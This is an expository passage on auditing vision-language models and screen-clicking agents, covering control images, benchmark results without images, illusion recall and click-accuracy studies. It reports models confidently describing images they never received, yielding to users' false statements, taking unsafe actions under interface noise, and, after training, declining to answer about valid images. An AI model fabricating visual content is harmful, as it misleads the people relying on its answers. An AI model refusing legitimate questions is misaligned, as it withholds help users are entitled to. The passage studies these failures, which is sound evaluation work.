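Storrs suggests that the deficits come from training data that name many objects but rarely describe the exact length or position of a line. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* similarly attributes failures on BabyVision, a benchmark that includes finding one odd pattern among 49, to the loss of visual details that are hard to put into words. Under either explanation, the vision encoder may never learn the details, or the language model may never learn to use them.

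*VRIQ* (2026) attributes about 56% of failures on visual reasoning puzzles to perception alone, 43% to perception and reasoning together, and 1% to reasoning alone. But its perception category includes counting and position as well as shape, so it could also include binding errors, which these percentages don't separate out.

Better evidence comes from measuring what an encoder preserves. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, drew scenes of 18 objects from 64 combinations of colour and shape. They defined binding information as

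I(O; Z) = H(O) − H(O|Z)

Here O is the list of combinations present, Z is the encoder's output, and H measures uncertainty in bits. H(O) is the uncertainty about the list before looking at the output, and H(O|Z) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. In the test scenes, H(O) was 39.9 bits. The best probe of DINOv2's single summary vector removed 19.4 bits (48.5%), while a probe of the vectors for all the patches removed 36.8 bits (92.2%).

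Most VLMs pass the vectors for all the patches to the language model, so an encoder like this one would give it nearly all the information it needs to bind colours to shapes. But Huang and colleagues tested the encoder without a language model or a question, so their result doesn't show that a VLM would use this information.

Some binding errors seem to arise after the encoder has captured the features. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B gives similar internal vectors to objects that share a colour or shape. During a search, the model's attention, which controls how much each visual token contributes to the answer, went mainly to distractors that shared a feature with the target. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and Webb, 2025) traces binding errors to failures in how VLMs use position to keep an object's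 features together.

Haputhanthri and colleagues then trained two versions of Qwen on displays with one target. One learned to list each item's position, colour and shape before answering, and the other learned to answer directly. Both were nearly perfect on new one-target displays. Only the version that listed the items did well on displays with several targets, even though extra targets should make a search easier. The other version had probably learned a regularity of the training displays instead of how to search.

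Changing the image can also help without any training. In *Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning*, Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) drew three horizontal lines across each display and told the model to scan it in order. They combined accuracy on displays with a target (a) and without one (b) into a single score, 2ab ÷ (a + b), which is zero for a model that always answers "absent". On flat displays, GPT-4o's score rose from 0.48 to 0.73 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 0.34 to 0.66. Text instructions alone were not enough. Like shrinking an image, drawing the lines adds no information about the items, so the original displays must already have contained the information needed for the higher scores. In 3D scenes, where GPT-4o already scored 0.91, its score rose by only 0.02.

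An experiment could separate the three explanations by combining several measurements on one model. Suppose the model looks for a red T in displays that have none. Some displays contain red Ls and black Ts, and others contain red and black Ls. The model could falsely report a red T in either kind by mistaking an L for a T, but only the first kind has a T whose shape it could wrongly combine with red. If it reports a red T in 30% of the first kind and 8% of the second, the 22-point difference is evidence of binding errors. The other measurements would come from displays that do contain a red T.

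| Measurement | Fault in seeing | Fault in binding | Fault in reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| False reports of a red T | Similar in both kinds of display | More common with black Ts | Similar in both kinds of display |
| Naming the quarter with the target, instead of yes or no | Still poor | Still poor | Much better |
| Probe for a red T in the visual tokens | Poor | Good if binding fails later, otherwise poor | Good |

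For length and size, the experimenter could put both lines in one image, ask which is longer, and check whether a probe of the encoder can recover the difference. If the probe succeeds but the model still fails in several answer formats, the encoder has preserved the lengths and the model probably has difficulty comparing them. The three models in the neuropsychological battery were proprietary, so outside researchers could vary the displays and questions but couldn't run the probe.

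## Checking that the answer came from the image

A model can describe an X-ray it never received, or give the textbook answer about a famous illusion without comparing the lines. Its reply may look exactly like one based on the image. An auditor can tell the difference by asking the same question about control images that each lack something the answer should depend on.

| Control | Explanation it rules out if the answer changes |
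|---|---|
| No image | The model answers from the question alone |
| Uniform patch in the image's average colour | The model has a default answer for any image, or goes by overall colour |
| Shuffled version | The answer comes from colours and local texture |
| Another crop of the same photograph | The answer comes from the setting, the lighting or the camera |
| Near-copy in which the correct answer changes | The model recognises the type of picture and gives its usual answer |

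The near-copy is the strictest control, because a model that gives the same answer to both images must be wrong about one of them. If a pair counts as correct only when both answers are right, random yes/no guessing scores 25% and always giving the same answer scores 0%.

Different ways of showing a model "nothing" can give different results. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) added an "unknown" option to yes/no questions about photographs. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-VL-32B chose it about 80% of the time when noise made up three quarters of the image, but never when there was no image. Noise may not be neutral for an encoder. *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic* (Lin, Qin and colleagues, 2026) fed white noise to the encoders DINOv2 and DINOv3 and found smooth patterns across the patches, though the noise contained none. The paper did not test whether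 such patterns affect a VLM's answers, but a uniform patch is a safer default.

### The illusory-face study

People often see faces in power sockets and wood grain, and usually read them as non-human. In *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing*, Chen, Soydaner and Saunders (2026) used 400 photographs, each with a face-like region that annotators had read as non-human. They asked models to classify each region as human, animal, cartoon, alien or other, and the prompt defined "human" as "a human face". They then repeated the question with three controls: a crop of the background, the region cut into an 8×8 grid and shuffled, and a uniform patch of the region's average colour.

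The table gives the percentage of "human" answers. Photographs of real faces show whether a model can use the category at all.

| Model | Face-like region | Background | Shuffled | Uniform patch | Real faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 59.0 | 12.2 | 25.0 | 0.0 | 100 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 51.2 | 51.5 | 59.0 | 100 | 100 |
| SmolVLM | 4.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 93.0 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 18.8 | 28.2 | 86.0 | 31.0 | 70.6 |

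LLaVA and Qwen2-VL have similar rates on the face-like regions, but they differ once we subtract the controls. LLaVA's rate is 34 points higher for the regions than for their shuffled versions, and 59 points higher than for the uniform patches. Qwen2-VL's rate is about 8 points lower for the regions than for the shuffled versions, and 49 points lower than for the uniform patches.

Compared with trials where there is nothing to see, the face-like region raises LLaVA's rate of "human" answers from 0% to 59% and lowers Qwen2-VL's from 100% to 51%. Both models therefore respond to the image, but only LLaVA's "human" answers depend on the arrangement of a face. With shuffled regions as the trials without a face, d' is about 0.9 for LLaVA and about −0.2 for Qwen2-VL.

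Chen and colleagues also sent Qwen2-VL the question without an image. It still answered "human", even when that option came last in the list. When they asked it to describe 20 of the uniform patches, it described a person every time, typically standing in a room with a white wall, while LLaVA described a wall.

SmolVLM gave about 19 "human" answers for the 400 intact regions and one for their shuffled versions, so its low rate doesn't mean that it ignores the face-like arrangement.

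CLIP's result shows that the shuffling control needs its own control, because shuffling also adds tile edges. Shuffling the region raised the "human" rate of CLIP ViT-B/32 from 19% to 86%, but drawing an 8×8 grid of lines over the intact region raised it to 72%. The lines can't be the whole explanation, because phase-scrambled and blurred regions, which have no tile edges, also got "human" 84 to 96% of the time. The same check on LLaVA would show how much of its 34-point difference comes from tile edges. All the models in the study are small and old, so its design is more useful today than the rates it reports.

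### How the wording of the categories changes the result

Chen and colleagues repeated the test with two other wordings. One gave only the category names, and the other added that the crop "may contain a face-like pattern" and widened "human" to include human-like face patterns.

| Wording | LLaVA: region | LLaVA: uniform patch | Qwen2-VL: region | Qwen2-VL: uniform patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names only | 11.0% | 12.0% | 8.8% | 0.0% |
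| Each category defined as a kind of face | 59.0% | 0.0% | 51.2% | 100% |
| Face suggested, category widened | 96.2% | 100% | 80.5% | 100% |

A broader definition of "human" justifies accepting more of the face-like regions, but not a plain patch of colour. The third wording produced the most "human" answers and made LLaVA's answers useless as evidence of a face. LLaVA favoured face-like regions over all three controls only with the second wording, so this preference depends on the question as well as the model.

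The answer also depends on the alternative descriptions offered. CLIP picks whichever description best matches the image, and hardly any image resembles "none of the above". When the researchers used several descriptions for each category, including concrete ones for "other" such as a texture with no face, the "human" rate for uniform patches fell to zero. Both CLIP models then gave "human" more often for intact regions than for shuffled ones. An audit therefore needs a realistic option for images that lack the feature, and exactly the same wording for the target and its controls.

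Pressure to answer can have a similar effect. *LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models on 800 generated images in which the name, time or object in question was missing or unreadable. The models were asked about each image in five tones, from a mild request to a demand. Firmer wording generally led to more invented answers, although some models invented the most at a middle level of firmness.

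### Benchmark scores without the images

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images and sent them, with no image attached, to models including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models described the missing image without any sign of doubt more than 60% of the time. Gemini-3-Pro, for example, gave a Texas licence plate number. Instructing the models to base their statements on the visual evidence made the problem worse in almost every model.

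The researchers then removed the images from six benchmarks without changing the prompts or telling the models. Four frontier models of the time kept 70 to 80% of their normal accuracy on average. The first two columns below give accuracy with and without images for three of the benchmarks, calculated from the study's counts where necessary. The last column gives accuracy with images after the cleaning procedure described below.

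| Benchmark | Model | With images | Without images | With images, after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (college subjects) | GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 67.1% |
| | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 68.2% |
| | Gemini-3-Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 41.1% |
| | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 39.1% |
| | Gemini-3-Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 52.3% |
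| MicroVQA (microscopy) | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 15.4% |
| | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 22.1% |
| | Gemini-3-Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 23.2% |

The share of its accuracy that a model keeps without images exaggerates the problem, because some correct answers are lucky guesses. On a yes/no benchmark, a model that scores 80% with images and guesses at random without them keeps 62.5% of its accuracy. On these three benchmarks, GPT-5.1 kept 63 to 71% and Gemini-3-Pro kept 47 to 55%. The multiple-choice prompts also required the models to answer. Still, MedXpertQA-MM and MicroVQA have five options, and every score without images is well above the 20% expected from random guessing, so the question text evidently contains a lot of information about the answers.

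Asadi and colleagues showed this more directly by training a small text-only model on 100,000 chest X-ray questions with the images removed. On the benchmark's held-out test, it outscored every frontier model they compared and scored, on average, more than 10% above radiologists. A high score on that benchmark is therefore poor evidence that a model can read an X-ray.

### Telling the model to guess

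Benchmark designers often look for questions that don't need an image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. When Asadi and colleagues did this with GPT-5.1, its accuracy was lower on all three benchmarks than when they removed the images without telling it. On MMMU-Pro, its accuracy was lower in 23 of 30 subjects, higher in five and the same in two.

They suggest that a model that behaves as if it had the image draws on patterns in the question that it doesn't use when guessing. Alternatively, the request to guess may make the model put less effort into the question. Either way, the guessing test misses some questions that a model can answer without the image. The no-image control should therefore use exactly the same prompt as the real test, with no mention that anything is missing.

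### Cleaning a benchmark

The proposed remedy, B-Clean, first tests every model being compared on the questions without their images. It removes each question that at least one model gets right, then tests the models with images on the rest. It removed 74 to 77% of the questions in the three benchmarks.

Luck accounts for part of that. If three models guessed independently among five options, the chance that at least one got a given question right would be 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. B-Clean would therefore remove about half the questions in such a benchmark even if none contained clues.

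The procedure also keeps questions whose wording points to a wrong answer. That may be why GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the cleaned MicroVQA, below chance even though it had the images. The researchers so advise against treating the cleaned scores as absolute measures. The new rankings are uncertain too. GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro swapped places on two benchmarks, but after cleaning they were only one to two points apart, and with about 500 questions each score has a standard error of about two points.

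A less strict version would do the no-image run three times, with the options in a new order each time, and drop only the questions that a model gets right every time. Random guessing among five options would get 0.8% of questions right all three times.

### Why a model answers without an image

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace the habit to training, which rewards a model for predicting the right answer A from a question Q and an image V. They compare the best possible model with the best model that ignores the image. The difference in their average loss, the quantity that training minimises, is

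H(A|Q) − H(A|Q,V) = I(A; V|Q)

Here H is the uncertainty about the answer, and I is the information that the image adds once the question is known. Suppose the answer to a question about X-rays is "no" 90% of the time, and the image always shows which answer is correct. A model that ignores the image and gives "no" a probability of 90% loses only 0.47 bits per question. If yes and no were equally common, it would lose a full bit. A model therefore gains little from using the image when the answer is easy to predict from the question.

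Ordinary training data also contain no missing or mismatched images, so training doesn't teach the model to decline. Ahmed and colleagues added such examples by pairing each question with its real image, a black image, a wrong image of the same kind (such as another patient's X-ray) and a wrong image of a different kind. Ten open models gave unsupported answers to 45 to 88% of the invalid images before this training and 3 to 18% after it. But the training also made the models sometimes decline to answer about a valid image. In four training runs of one model, this happened 3.5 to 25% of the time.

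The remaining errors were mostly on wrong images of the same kind. *Detect Before You Leap* (2026), which tries to catch unsupported answers before the user sees them, also treats unrelated real images as the main difficulty, since simple pixel checks detect blank ones. An audit with only blank controls could therefore pass a model that would report on the wrong patient's scan.

A model that uses the image may still give the same answer without it, because the image may support what the model would have guessed. For this reason, *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares the two answers to label responses as unsupported but treats the label only as a proxy. A near-copy is more informative because the answer its image supports can differ from the model's likely guess.

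### Removing part of the image

A model can depend on the image for its answer and still need very little of it. Lan and colleagues tested seven models on POPE, a benchmark of questions about whether a given object is in a photograph. Without an image, the models scored 50 to 57%, close to chance. But randomly deleting 75% of the visual tokens reduced the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-4B by only about 3%.

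The deletion took place after the vision encoder had spread information between patches, so the remaining tokens could still contain information about the areas whose tokens were deleted. Blacking out 75% of the photograph before encoding reduced LLaVA's accuracy much more, from 94% to 76%. Token deletion therefore shows that the tokens are redundant, but not that the model could do without three quarters of the picture.

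The researchers next hid only the object in question by painting its pixels black. Qwen3-VL-32B still reported the object in 90% of the POPE photographs, compared with 96% before. The model may have inferred the object from its surroundings, but it could also have used the object's outline, such as the shape of a baseball glove, which was still visible. Covering the object with a black rectangle, which also hid the outline and a little of the surroundings, lowered the rate to 74%.

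In the near-copies, an image generator replaced the object with an unrelated one, which made "no" the correct answer. Six models still answered "yes" to between 27% (Qwen3-VL-4B) and 63% (LLaVA) of the questions. Some of these errors could come from imperfect edits, so auditors should check that each near-copy changes the correct answer.

A model can also become less confident without changing its yes/no answer. Lan and colleagues recorded the margin, log p(yes) − log p(no), and found that it shrank when they hid or replaced the object, even in many cases where the answer stayed the same. A drop from 4 to 1, for example, lowers the probability of yes from 98% to 73%, so the model has responded to the missing evidence even though its answer is still yes.

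### Recall of famous illusions

A model can answer correctly without comparing the lines or circles in a famous illusion if it has learned from textbook explanations that they are equal.

*The Illusion-Illusion* (Ullman, 2024) tested this with near-copies of ten illusions that no longer produced the illusion, such as arrows with shafts of plainly different lengths or an ordinary duck in place of the duck-rabbit figure. GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini Pro treated most of these images as illusions, and nearly all of them when the prompt began with "In the following visual illusion". That second result could reflect acceptance of the user's statement as much as recall of the original illusions.

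Ullman also included simple images to check that the models could answer the basic question, and some models labeled even these as illusions. The experiment used only ten images of each type and models from 2024, so it shows that the error exists but not how common it is now.

*Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* describes VI-Probe, a larger test with 27 illusions. The researchers altered the property being judged by varying amounts. For example, they made two equal circles unequal, which changed the correct answer. They also made matching controls without the elements that cause the illusion. A model scored only if it correctly answered both the question and its reverse.

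| Model | Original illusion | Altered illusion | Original control | Altered control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.7% | 4.5% | 96.6% | 52.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.9% | 27.6% | 89.0% | 49.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.5% | 50.7% | 83.8% | 61.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.4% | 14.1% | 74.5% | 10.7% |

GPT-5 gave the textbook answer to the illusions almost every time, whether or not it was still true, so its 48% average was not the result of guessing. Because it detected about half of the differences in the controls, poor perception can't explain why it missed nearly all of them in the illusions.

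The study summarises this with a multiplier, R, which is the fall in accuracy on the illusions divided by the fall on the controls. A value above 1 suggests recall, and GPT-5's is 87.3 ÷ 44.3, or 1.97. A low value is harder to interpret. Claude Haiku 4.5 has an R of 0.23 because its accuracy hardly changed when the illusions were altered, while Qwen2.5-VL-3B has an R of 0.13 because it was already poor on the original illusions. R is therefore only useful alongside the four accuracies.

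The researchers also told the models to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully. On illusions of size, GPT-5's accuracy rose by 64 points on the altered images and fell by 84 points on the originals. The researchers take the rise as a sign that GPT-5 can see the differences once it stops relying on memory. But accuracy on the altered images would also rise if the instruction merely changed the model's usual answer from "same" to "different". GPT-5 lost more on the originals than it gained on the altered images, so these results don't show that it became better at telling the two apart.

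### Varying the instructions

Watanabe's study of Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 used reversed illusions to separate the effect of the fins from a bias towards one side. It also varied what the models were told, pairing each image with eight versions of the question. One version included a false statement about which side was larger, and others warned about appearances, named the illusion or gave the true answer.

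When the question was about how the figure looked, naming the illusion or telling the models the true answer did not reduce their illusion answers. Warning them not to be fooled did, especially when they could reason first. Asking about the physical facts instead nearly eliminated Sonnet's illusion answers and reduced Haiku's to 13% or less. So these models don't confuse the illusion with reality, even though they report it when asked about appearance.

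On control images, where the false statement named a random side, Sonnet agreed with it in 84% of the answers that named a side. On the illusions, where the statement always contradicted the illusion, at least 81% of such answers matched the illusion. Something about the figure therefore influenced Sonnet more than the statement did, even though Sonnet tended to accept the statement on control images.

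Reversing the fins rules out a memorised answer, but a model might still see which line has outward-pointing fins and apply a remembered rule that such lines look longer. A better test would use a new illusion that nobody has described in writing, with people's answers as the standard.

As with the Kanizsa triangle, recognition was clearly enough to produce the illusion answer for the Fraser spiral and two patterns that seem to move. Both models gave that answer in at least 94% of calls about the controls for these figures, although the controls lack the features that produce the effect in people.

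### From results to a likely explanation

The table lists the likeliest reading of each pattern and a test that could prove it wrong.

| Pattern of results | Likeliest reading | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Near chance in every answer format; answer probabilities are the same for the image and its near-copy; a probe finds nothing | Not seen | Make the feature larger or stronger, to check that the model understands the question |
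| Wrong answers, but the probabilities follow the image, a probe succeeds or another answer format works | Seen but not reported | Ask for a choice between two images instead of a number or a yes |
| Right on a familiar image, same answer on its near-copy, but right on plain versions of both | Recalled | Use new drawings without the familiar look |
| About as accurate with no image or the wrong image | Guessed | Balance the answers and remove clues from the question |
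| Answer changes with the near-copy and doesn't persist on the other controls | Taken from the image | Vary colour, position and background, in case one of them gave the answer away |

The second row needs some caution, because a successful probe shows only that the information is present, and the model may be unable to use it.

One model can fit different rows on different questions, even when the questions are about the same image. In the rotating-snakes illusion, rings of coloured segments appear to turn. Watanabe found that the models reported rotation in at least 92% of calls even for a control version that people see as still, which suggests recall. But when Sonnet could reason and had to name the direction of rotation, 99% of its answers matched the direction predicted by the order of light and dark segments. The predicted direction switched when the order did. Haiku chose the same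 direction regardless of the order.

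## Testing agents that click on screens

A screen agent responds to a user's instruction, such as "Review the invoice details", with actions instead of sentences. Software runs the model in a loop. On each pass, the software takes a screenshot and sends it to the model with the instruction and a short history of earlier screenshots and actions. The model chooses an element on the screen and writes a command with coordinates, for example to click 1,888 pixels from the left edge and 438 from the top. The software then performs the click.

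An agent can click the right element and still fail a task. *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 2,910 short web tasks and scores the final state of the page. One page has three similar tables, labelled Orders, Invoices and Payouts. The agent must filter the Invoices table for late payments in euros and then press that table's Apply button. An agent that sets the filters but never presses Apply leaves the table unfiltered, even if it could describe the page perfectly. An auditor therefore needs to record where each click landed, which element was there and the state of the page afterwards.

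### Changing the page and keeping the task

Web pages make convenient stimuli because the code for a page's appearance (CSS) is separate from its content. An experimenter can save a copy of a page and change one visual property in steps without changing the instruction, the text or what any button does.

| Property | Possible steps | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Text contrast | From black on white to pale grey on white | Change only the label, not the button's outline |
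| Button size | 8 to 48 pixels | Put the label next to the button, so that it stays equally legible |
| Spacing | Gaps of 0 to 32 pixels | Keep the buttons the same size |
| Overlap | Another window covers 0 to 75% of the button | Make sure the visible part still responds to clicks |
| Similar buttons | 1 to 16, with different labels | Make sure only one fits the instruction |

Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?*, made CSS changes of this kind to copies of five real websites and ran 50 trials per variant. Their agents could choose any item on the page, so the results show preferences rather than errors. Enlarging an item's card from 0.8 to 1.5 times its normal size raised its click rate by 20%. In an audit, enlarging the correct button could therefore improve accuracy just because the agent favours large items. Enlarging a wrong button on some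 trials would reveal this.

Comparing the large and small elements already in a program is less informative. *MedSPOT* (2026) reports that the smallest elements in clinical software were consistently the hardest to locate. By its default definition, a small element covers less than 0.04% of the screen, or about 29×29 pixels on a 1920×1080 display. But small elements are often icons in dense toolbars, so crowding and unfamiliar symbols could also explain the errors.

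### From button size to a minimum safe size

Suppose an auditor tests square buttons of six sizes, with 1,000 trials per size and a new page layout each time. Clicks aimed at the right button scatter around its centre with a standard deviation of σ pixels in each direction. On a fraction λ of trials, the agent goes for a wrong button, however large the right one is. The expected accuracy for a button with sides of s pixels is

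P(s) = (1 − λ) × [2Φ(s/2σ) − 1]²

Here Φ(x) is the share of a normal curve that lies below x. The part in square brackets is the chance that a click falls within the button's width, and squaring it applies the same condition to the height. With σ = 5 pixels and λ = 1%, the psychometric function has these values:

| Side of the button | 8 px | 12 px | 16 px | 24 px | 32 px | 48 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
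| Clicks on the right button | 32.9% | 58.7% | 78.5% | 95.8% | 98.7% | 99.0% |

The curve crosses 50% at about 11 pixels, but an agent that misses half its clicks is too unreliable to deploy. If the operator can accept failures on 2% of clicks, the relevant point is 98%, which the curve reaches at 28 pixels.

The measurements also have to rule out a higher failure rate. At 32 pixels, the auditor would expect about 13 failures in 1,000 trials, which would give an upper 95% confidence limit of about 2.1%. At 48 pixels, ten failures would give a limit of about 1.7%. On this evidence, the minimum safe size is 48 pixels, though more trials might justify 32.

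Making buttons larger never raises accuracy above 99%, because the agent still sometimes chooses the wrong button. If a 1% error rate is too high, as it may be for a button that deletes files, the operator needs a confirmation step.

The spacing between buttons affects where missed clicks land. In a grid of touching 24-pixel buttons, scatter would put about 3% of clicks on a neighbouring button. With 8-pixel gaps, nearly all of those clicks would land on the background instead.

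These sizes refer to the resized image, so if a 3840-pixel-wide screenshot shrinks to 1456 pixels, 28 pixels correspond to about 74 on the screen. The result also applies only to buttons that look like those tested. In an experiment with 26 people, *Thermodynamic Human-Computer Interaction* (2026) measured a scatter of about 10.5 pixels for high-contrast buttons with clear labels and 13.0 pixels for low-contrast ones with ambiguous labels. An agent's scatter might also change with contrast, so the auditor should repeat the test with the palest buttons the agent will encounter.

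### Zoom, restyling and relational instructions

In *GUI-Perturbed*, Wang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test, but with only one strength of each change. They took 390 steps, each with one correct element, from archived web pages and rendered every page in four ways: unchanged, at 70% browser zoom, with smaller text, and with new styling and shuffled buttons. Direct instructions named the element, while relational ones gave its position, as in "Click on the button above 'Email'". Three open 7-billion-parameter models, all descended from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, had to respond with a single click.

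| Model | Direct, normal size | Direct, 70% zoom | Relational, normal size | Relational, 70% zoom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA1-7B | 92.8% | 89.2% | 65.8% | 57.8% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 91.0% | 84.9% | 35.0% | 29.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.9% | 83.6% | 45.0% | 40.1% |

Zooming out lowered accuracy by 3 to 8 points, and the drop was statistically significant in nine of 12 comparisons. Smaller text had no significant effect, but the software reduced text only to 80% of its original size and never below 11 pixels, so a 12-pixel label lost just one pixel.

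Wang and colleagues attribute the effect of zoom to memorised positions, because models sometimes clicked where the target would have been at normal size. But a 70% zoom also halves the area of every target, which could cause some of the errors by itself. Shifting the page without shrinking it would distinguish between the two explanations.

Restyling hardly changed average accuracy, but it changed many individual answers. Of 4,680 paired trials, 378 went from right to wrong and 320 from wrong to right. An agent could therefore fail at steps it used to handle after a website is redesigned, even if its overall score stays the same.

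The relational instructions lowered accuracy by 27 to 56 points, far more than any visual change. They alter the task but not the picture, since the model has to find a landmark and then work out which element is next to it. Letting UI-TARS reason first reduced its drop from 63 to 49 points. The software also picked the landmark after changing the page, so the relational instruction could differ between two versions of the same page. The direct instructions therefore measure visual robustness more cleanly.

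### Pop-ups, delays and other interface noise

In *RealGUINoise*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested seven agents on 207 complete web and mobile tasks, with and without 42 kinds of disturbance, such as pop-ups, delays, misleading titles and low-contrast text. Six agents used GPT-5.5 and one used Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had three attempts of up to ten steps, and a task counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. The table covers four of the agents.

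| Agent | Input besides screenshots | Solved, clean | Solved, noisy | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Operating Computer | None | 85.6% | 71.4% | 16.6% |
| WebVoyager | Text of page elements | 31.3% | 17.9% | 42.9% |
| Mobile-Agent-E | Recognised text and icons | 40.0% | 25.7% | 35.8% |
| AppAgent | List of screen elements | 40.0% | 8.6% | 78.6% |

Across all seven agents, the relative drop ranged from 13.8% to 78.6%. This measure makes weak agents look more fragile. The first three agents in the table each lost 13 to 14 points, but their relative drops differ widely because they started from different levels. AppAgent's drop is larger than theirs on both measures, but it is based on only 35 tasks. AppAgent solved 14 of them without noise and three with it.

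Scoring an agent on the best of three attempts can also hide a loss of reliability. If the agent's chance of success on one attempt fell from 90% to 60%, its score would fall only from 99.9% to 93.6%.

Most of these disturbances test more than vision. The ones Wu and colleagues class as visual lowered success by 16.0%, while those that affect timing lowered it by 35.3%. Even the visual class includes a cookie banner that blocks the page and an invisible frame that intercepts clicks, and both may require extra actions. Purely cosmetic changes, such as a grey blur, had almost no effect. The success of OpenManus, an agent that receives no screenshots, still fell by 13.8%.

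Noise also made the agents less safe. The share of runs without an unsafe action or outcome fell from 98.6% to 78.6% for the agent based on Claude and from 100% to 54.3% for AppAgent. GPT-5.5 labelled the runs, and its labels matched those of human reviewers on 97% of the safety cases in a pilot.

ComponentBench isolates the visual part better. Guan and colleagues ran the same tasks in several modes. In one, the agent received only a screenshot and had to give coordinates. In another, it also received the accessibility tree and chose an element by its number. Screen readers use this tree, which describes the page's elements in text. On average, medium clutter reduced success by 14.3% with screenshots alone and by 0.2% with the tree. Compact spacing reduced it by 13.6% and 4.5%, respectively.

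The cluttered pages had different tasks from the plain ones, but harder tasks should have hurt the agents in both modes. The extra loss with screenshots alone must come from finding the element in the picture or aiming at it. GPT-5.4 did better with screenshots alone on plain pages (86.1% against 81.6%) and better with the tree on cluttered ones (82.3% against 72.6%).

### Where the wrong clicks land

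Most benchmarks count a click on blank space and a click on the wrong button as the same error. In *ConClick*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined where ten open models' wrong clicks landed in five screenshot datasets. Depending on the model and dataset, 64 to 95% of wrong clicks hit an element other than the target. Random clicks on the same screenshots would have hit one much less often, with medians of 23 to 39% across the datasets.

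Suppose an agent is told to review an invoice and clicks in the wrong place. A click on the background usually changes nothing, so the agent can try again, but a click on "Pay now" sends money that it may not be able to get back. The page that loads after the payment could also look like progress, both to the agent and to anyone who checks its log.

Different models often make the same mistake, so asking a second model to confirm a click is a weaker safeguard than it seems. In 55 to 79% of the examples that at least two models got wrong, at least two chose the same wrong element.

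The 64 to 95% range is probably higher than the share of wrong clicks that would do something, because the software that detected elements also marked ordinary text, much of which doesn't respond to clicks. Most of the errors appear to be real mistakes. Gemini 3.5 Flash reviewed 500 of them and judged that in 94% of them, only the intended target fit the instruction.

Most of the wrong clicks landed well away from the target. In every pairing, the largest group landed on elements outside a box three times the target's width and height. These errors count toward λ rather than scatter in the formula for button size, so larger buttons might not prevent them.

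A more accurate agent can also click on wrong elements more often. On ScreenSpot-Pro, a benchmark of high-resolution professional software, GUI-Libra-8B hit the target more often than UI-TARS-1.5-7B (54.8% against 49.6%), but it also hit wrong elements more often (38.2% against 33.0%).

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B to prefer the target over elements that other models had wrongly chosen, and added a step that enlarges and compares promising regions. Accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro rose from 54.7% to 72.4%. Clicks on wrong elements fell from 33.8% to 25.9% of all clicks, and clicks on the background fell from about 11% to under 2%. As a result, wrong elements accounted for 94% of the remaining errors, up from 75%.

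### Misreading, bad planning and poor aim

A wrong click can have several causes. In *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough*, Choi, Ko and colleagues (2026) sort the failures of screen agents into four types. The rates are for GPT-5.4-mini on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks.

| Type of failure | Example | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive failure | The agent follows the wrong step of its plan or stops too early | 82.6% |
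| Visual state misunderstanding | It believes a menu is open when it is closed | 73.1% |
| Hidden operation blindness | It doesn't find a command that is inside a menu | 67.1% |
| Grounding error | It means to click the right item and misses | 27.5% |

The rates add up to 250% because an AI judge could give one task several labels, which means they don't show which failure came first. An agent that misreads a filter may then make a bad plan, so an auditor should also note the earliest wrong step.

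The mix of error types depends on the interface. In a sample of 50 tasks from WebForge, a web benchmark, grounding errors were the most common type at 70.0%, and hidden operations caused problems in only 8.0%. Choi and colleagues attribute this to the many small targets on web pages.

Reducing one type of error can increase another. When the researchers added full screenshots from earlier tasks to the model's input, misreadings on OSWorld fell from 73.1% to 69.6%, but grounding errors rose from 27.5% to 36.1%.

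The judge labelled a miss as a grounding error only if the agent's written reasoning named the right target. That reasoning may not reflect how the model arrived at its coordinates. On a controlled page, an auditor can test the stages directly by asking three questions in separate chats:

1. Which of these numbered buttons fits the instruction?
2. What are the coordinates of button 7?
3. What is the next action in this task?

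Errors on the first question suggest misreading, and errors on the second suggest poor aim. If the model gets both right but the third wrong, the problem is probably planning.

*See, Plan, Snap* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compares seeing with acting in Scratch, a children's programming tool in which users drag blocks together. GPT-5 correctly answered 90.5% of 200 questions about screenshots, such as whether two blocks were connected, but completed only 23.3% of 60 single drags on the first attempt. Even when given the correct starting point, it chose a valid place to drop the block only about 30% of the time.

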